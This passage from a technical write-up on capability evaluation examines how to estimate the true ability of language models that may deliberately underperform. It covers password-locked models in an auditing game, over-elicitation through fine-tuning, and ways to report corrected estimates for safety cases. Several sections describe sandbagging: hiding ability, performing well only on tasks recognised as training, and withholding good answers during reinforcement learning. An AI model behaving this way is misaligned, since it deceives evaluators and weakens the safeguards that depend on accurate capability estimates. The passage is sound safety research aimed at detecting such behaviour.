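| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37% | 45% | 54% | 213% |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59% | 96% | 100% | 111% |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% | 277% |

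Training always raised the models' scores above those they reached with the password. This looks like over-elicitation, in which training adds ability instead of revealing it. Some shares exceeded 200% partly because the gaps were small, so the excess in points is a better measure. For Cedar, it ranged from 1 to 9 points and averaged about 4.

Benign models gained a similar amount from training. The researchers reported results for 18 combinations of a benign model and a test, including the original Llama models but excluding noughts and crosses. Training raised these scores by 4.6 points on average, and by 10 points for Baobab on science and for the reference model on reasoning. Subtracting the average benign gain from Cedar's trained scores would therefore have brought them close to the password scores.

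Oak's result is harder to explain, because training raised its score by 36 points while the password raised it by only 13. The Llama model that Oak came from scored about 56% on the same challenges, and the same training raised that to 63%. Oak's trained score of 64% closes 277% of the gap if its true ability is taken to be its score with the password, 129% if it is the original Llama model's score, and 103% if it is the Llama model's score after training.

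The password score probably understates Oak's ability here. On general reasoning, where Oak was not meant to sandbag, it scored 80% with or without the password, while the original model scored 88%. A single demonstration raised Oak's score to 87%. Building the lock seems to have reduced performance in ways the password didn't reverse. If the same happened on the hacking challenges, most of the 36 points were recovered ability, and only the last few came from the general benefit of training.

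Noughts and crosses is a clear case of over-elicitation. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Training raised Maple from 5% to 59% and Baobab from 28% to 98%, though neither model had any hidden ability.

The blue team also inflated the gains by testing six checkpoints, one of them untrained, and keeping the one that scored best on the evaluation itself. If chance alone gave the checkpoints' scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of six would be about 3.8 points too high on average.

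Subtracting an average benign gain also leaves any one model's estimate quite uncertain. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, so the two had the same ability. On coding, training raised the reference model's score by 8 points and Yew's by 0, though the learning rates differed and training may have affected the extra layers. False correction can evidently vary by several points even between models of the same ability.

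### Fine-tuned performance as the true ability

An ordinary suspect model has no password, so an evaluator who treats its score after fine-tuning as its true ability may underestimate it. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models to criticise faulty code, the models never reached the score they got with the password, however many reference critiques they saw. Demonstrations of a different task may not help. Training on other tests barely improved Oak's hacking score, although Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges from a science demonstration.

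A score that is too high is harder to spot than one that is too low. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a gain in performance doesn't by itself show whether training revealed a capability or created one. That depends on whether the model could already produce the right behaviour within a realistic budget.

Their formula for reinforcement learning shows how large a gain can be without any new capability. Suppose training rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and penalises the model for moving away from its original answers with strength β. At the optimum,

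logit P(after) = logit P(before) + 1/β.

With β = 0.2, the shift is 5 logits, which raises a success rate of 1% to 60%. The same shift raises a success rate of one in a billion to about one in seven million, which is still effectively zero. Training that only makes existing answers more likely can therefore produce a large gain only if the model sometimes gave the right answer before.

An evaluator could check whether a model already had a capability before training by sampling the untrained model many times. If that model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. This check works for free-text answers that are hard to guess, but not for multiple choice. It can also mislead when the model's ability is well hidden, because the right answer may never appear in the samples. The evaluator would then mistake a recovered capability for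 a new one.

Another approach is to measure how much the model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is its average loss on new examples after all the training. In bits, the loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

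Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, for a loss of 2 bits, and end at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. If the first model's loss drops to its final level after four examples, its EDL is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100, its EDL is about 75 bits. The first model needed far less information from the training data, which suggests that it already had the ability.

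A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a simple rule, so a model might learn something new but simple and still have a low EDL. EDL also depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so the evaluator should run the same training on benign models for comparison.

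Fine-tuned performance is the right reference if the evaluator wants to know what someone with the model's weights could achieve through similar training. For that purpose, Oak's 64% is the relevant figure regardless of how much of the ability the training added, provided that the gain also appears on fresh questions. Fine-tuned performance is only a rough guide to what the model could already do before fine-tuning, and the evaluator should subtract the gain that benign models get from the same training.

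### What password-locked models may not represent

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password lock can be a simple rule, while a real model might hide its ability in ways that depend on the context. Their locked models had also received extra training in the hidden skill, which may have made that skill easier to elicit. In a toy experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

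The models in the auditing game were trained directly on when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model without such training might have to work out in its visible reasoning when and how to fail, which would make it easier to catch. It could also be harder to correct, because it might perform well on tasks it recognises as training and continue to underperform elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, it could avoid good answers so consistently that there would be nothing to reward. The game used only tests with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model.

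If real sandbagging is harder to undo than a password lock, validation will overstate the share of the gap that the correction recovers. This problem affects the estimate of false correction less, because that estimate comes from benign models.

Password locks are also a poor substitute for ordinary causes of under-elicitation, such as cut-off answers and awkward formats. An evaluator can reproduce these causes directly, for example by testing a model with a limit of 1,000 tokens and using its score under a generous limit as the reference. A correction method that will be used in such cases should pass this kind of test too.

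### Reporting the estimate

A report should give the uncorrected estimate, the corrected one, the assumption that links them, and a range of estimates for other plausible losses. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful way to state the assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In the template, a model's failure on a set of hacking tasks is used as evidence that it can't find real vulnerabilities, and a separate claim that the tasks and test conditions are representative supports this inference. The template also lists reasons the argument could fail, called defeaters.

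In an invented example, a model solves 70 of 200 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. After training on one demonstration, with the checkpoint chosen using other questions, it solves 120, so its estimated ability rises from −0.62 to 0.41. The example assumes that benign models gain an average of 0.21 logits from the same training, with a standard deviation of 0.16. These figures come from the 18 benign results in the auditing game, converted to logits. Subtracting the average benign gain from 0.41 gives a corrected estimate of 0.20, with an interval that includes the variation between benign models.

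| Assumption | Ability | 95% interval | Expected score without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost nothing, and training taught it everything it gained | −0.62 | −0.91 to −0.33 | 35% |
| Training removed the whole loss and otherwise helped as much as it helps benign models | 0.20 | −0.23 to 0.62 | 55% |
| As above, but a loss of 0.5 logits remains | 0.70 | 0.27 to 1.12 | 67% |
| As above, but a loss of 1 logit remains | 1.20 | 0.77 to 1.62 | 77% |

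Each interval covers only the error under its own assumption, so the evaluator should not present any one of them as the full uncertainty. Evaluations alone can't establish an upper bound on capability, so they can't determine the largest remaining loss the table should include. The evaluator has to decide how large a loss is plausible and justify that choice, for example by citing the largest loss the method left in any locked model during validation.

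It also helps to report how much remaining loss would change the decision. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could score 70%, which corresponds to an ability of 0.85. The corrected estimate and the top of its interval are both below this threshold, but a remaining loss of just over 0.2 logits would push the top of the interval past it, and a loss of about 0.65 logits would push the estimate past it too. If the method left 0.3 logits unrecovered in some of the locked models, the evaluator could not rule out that this model needs the safeguards.
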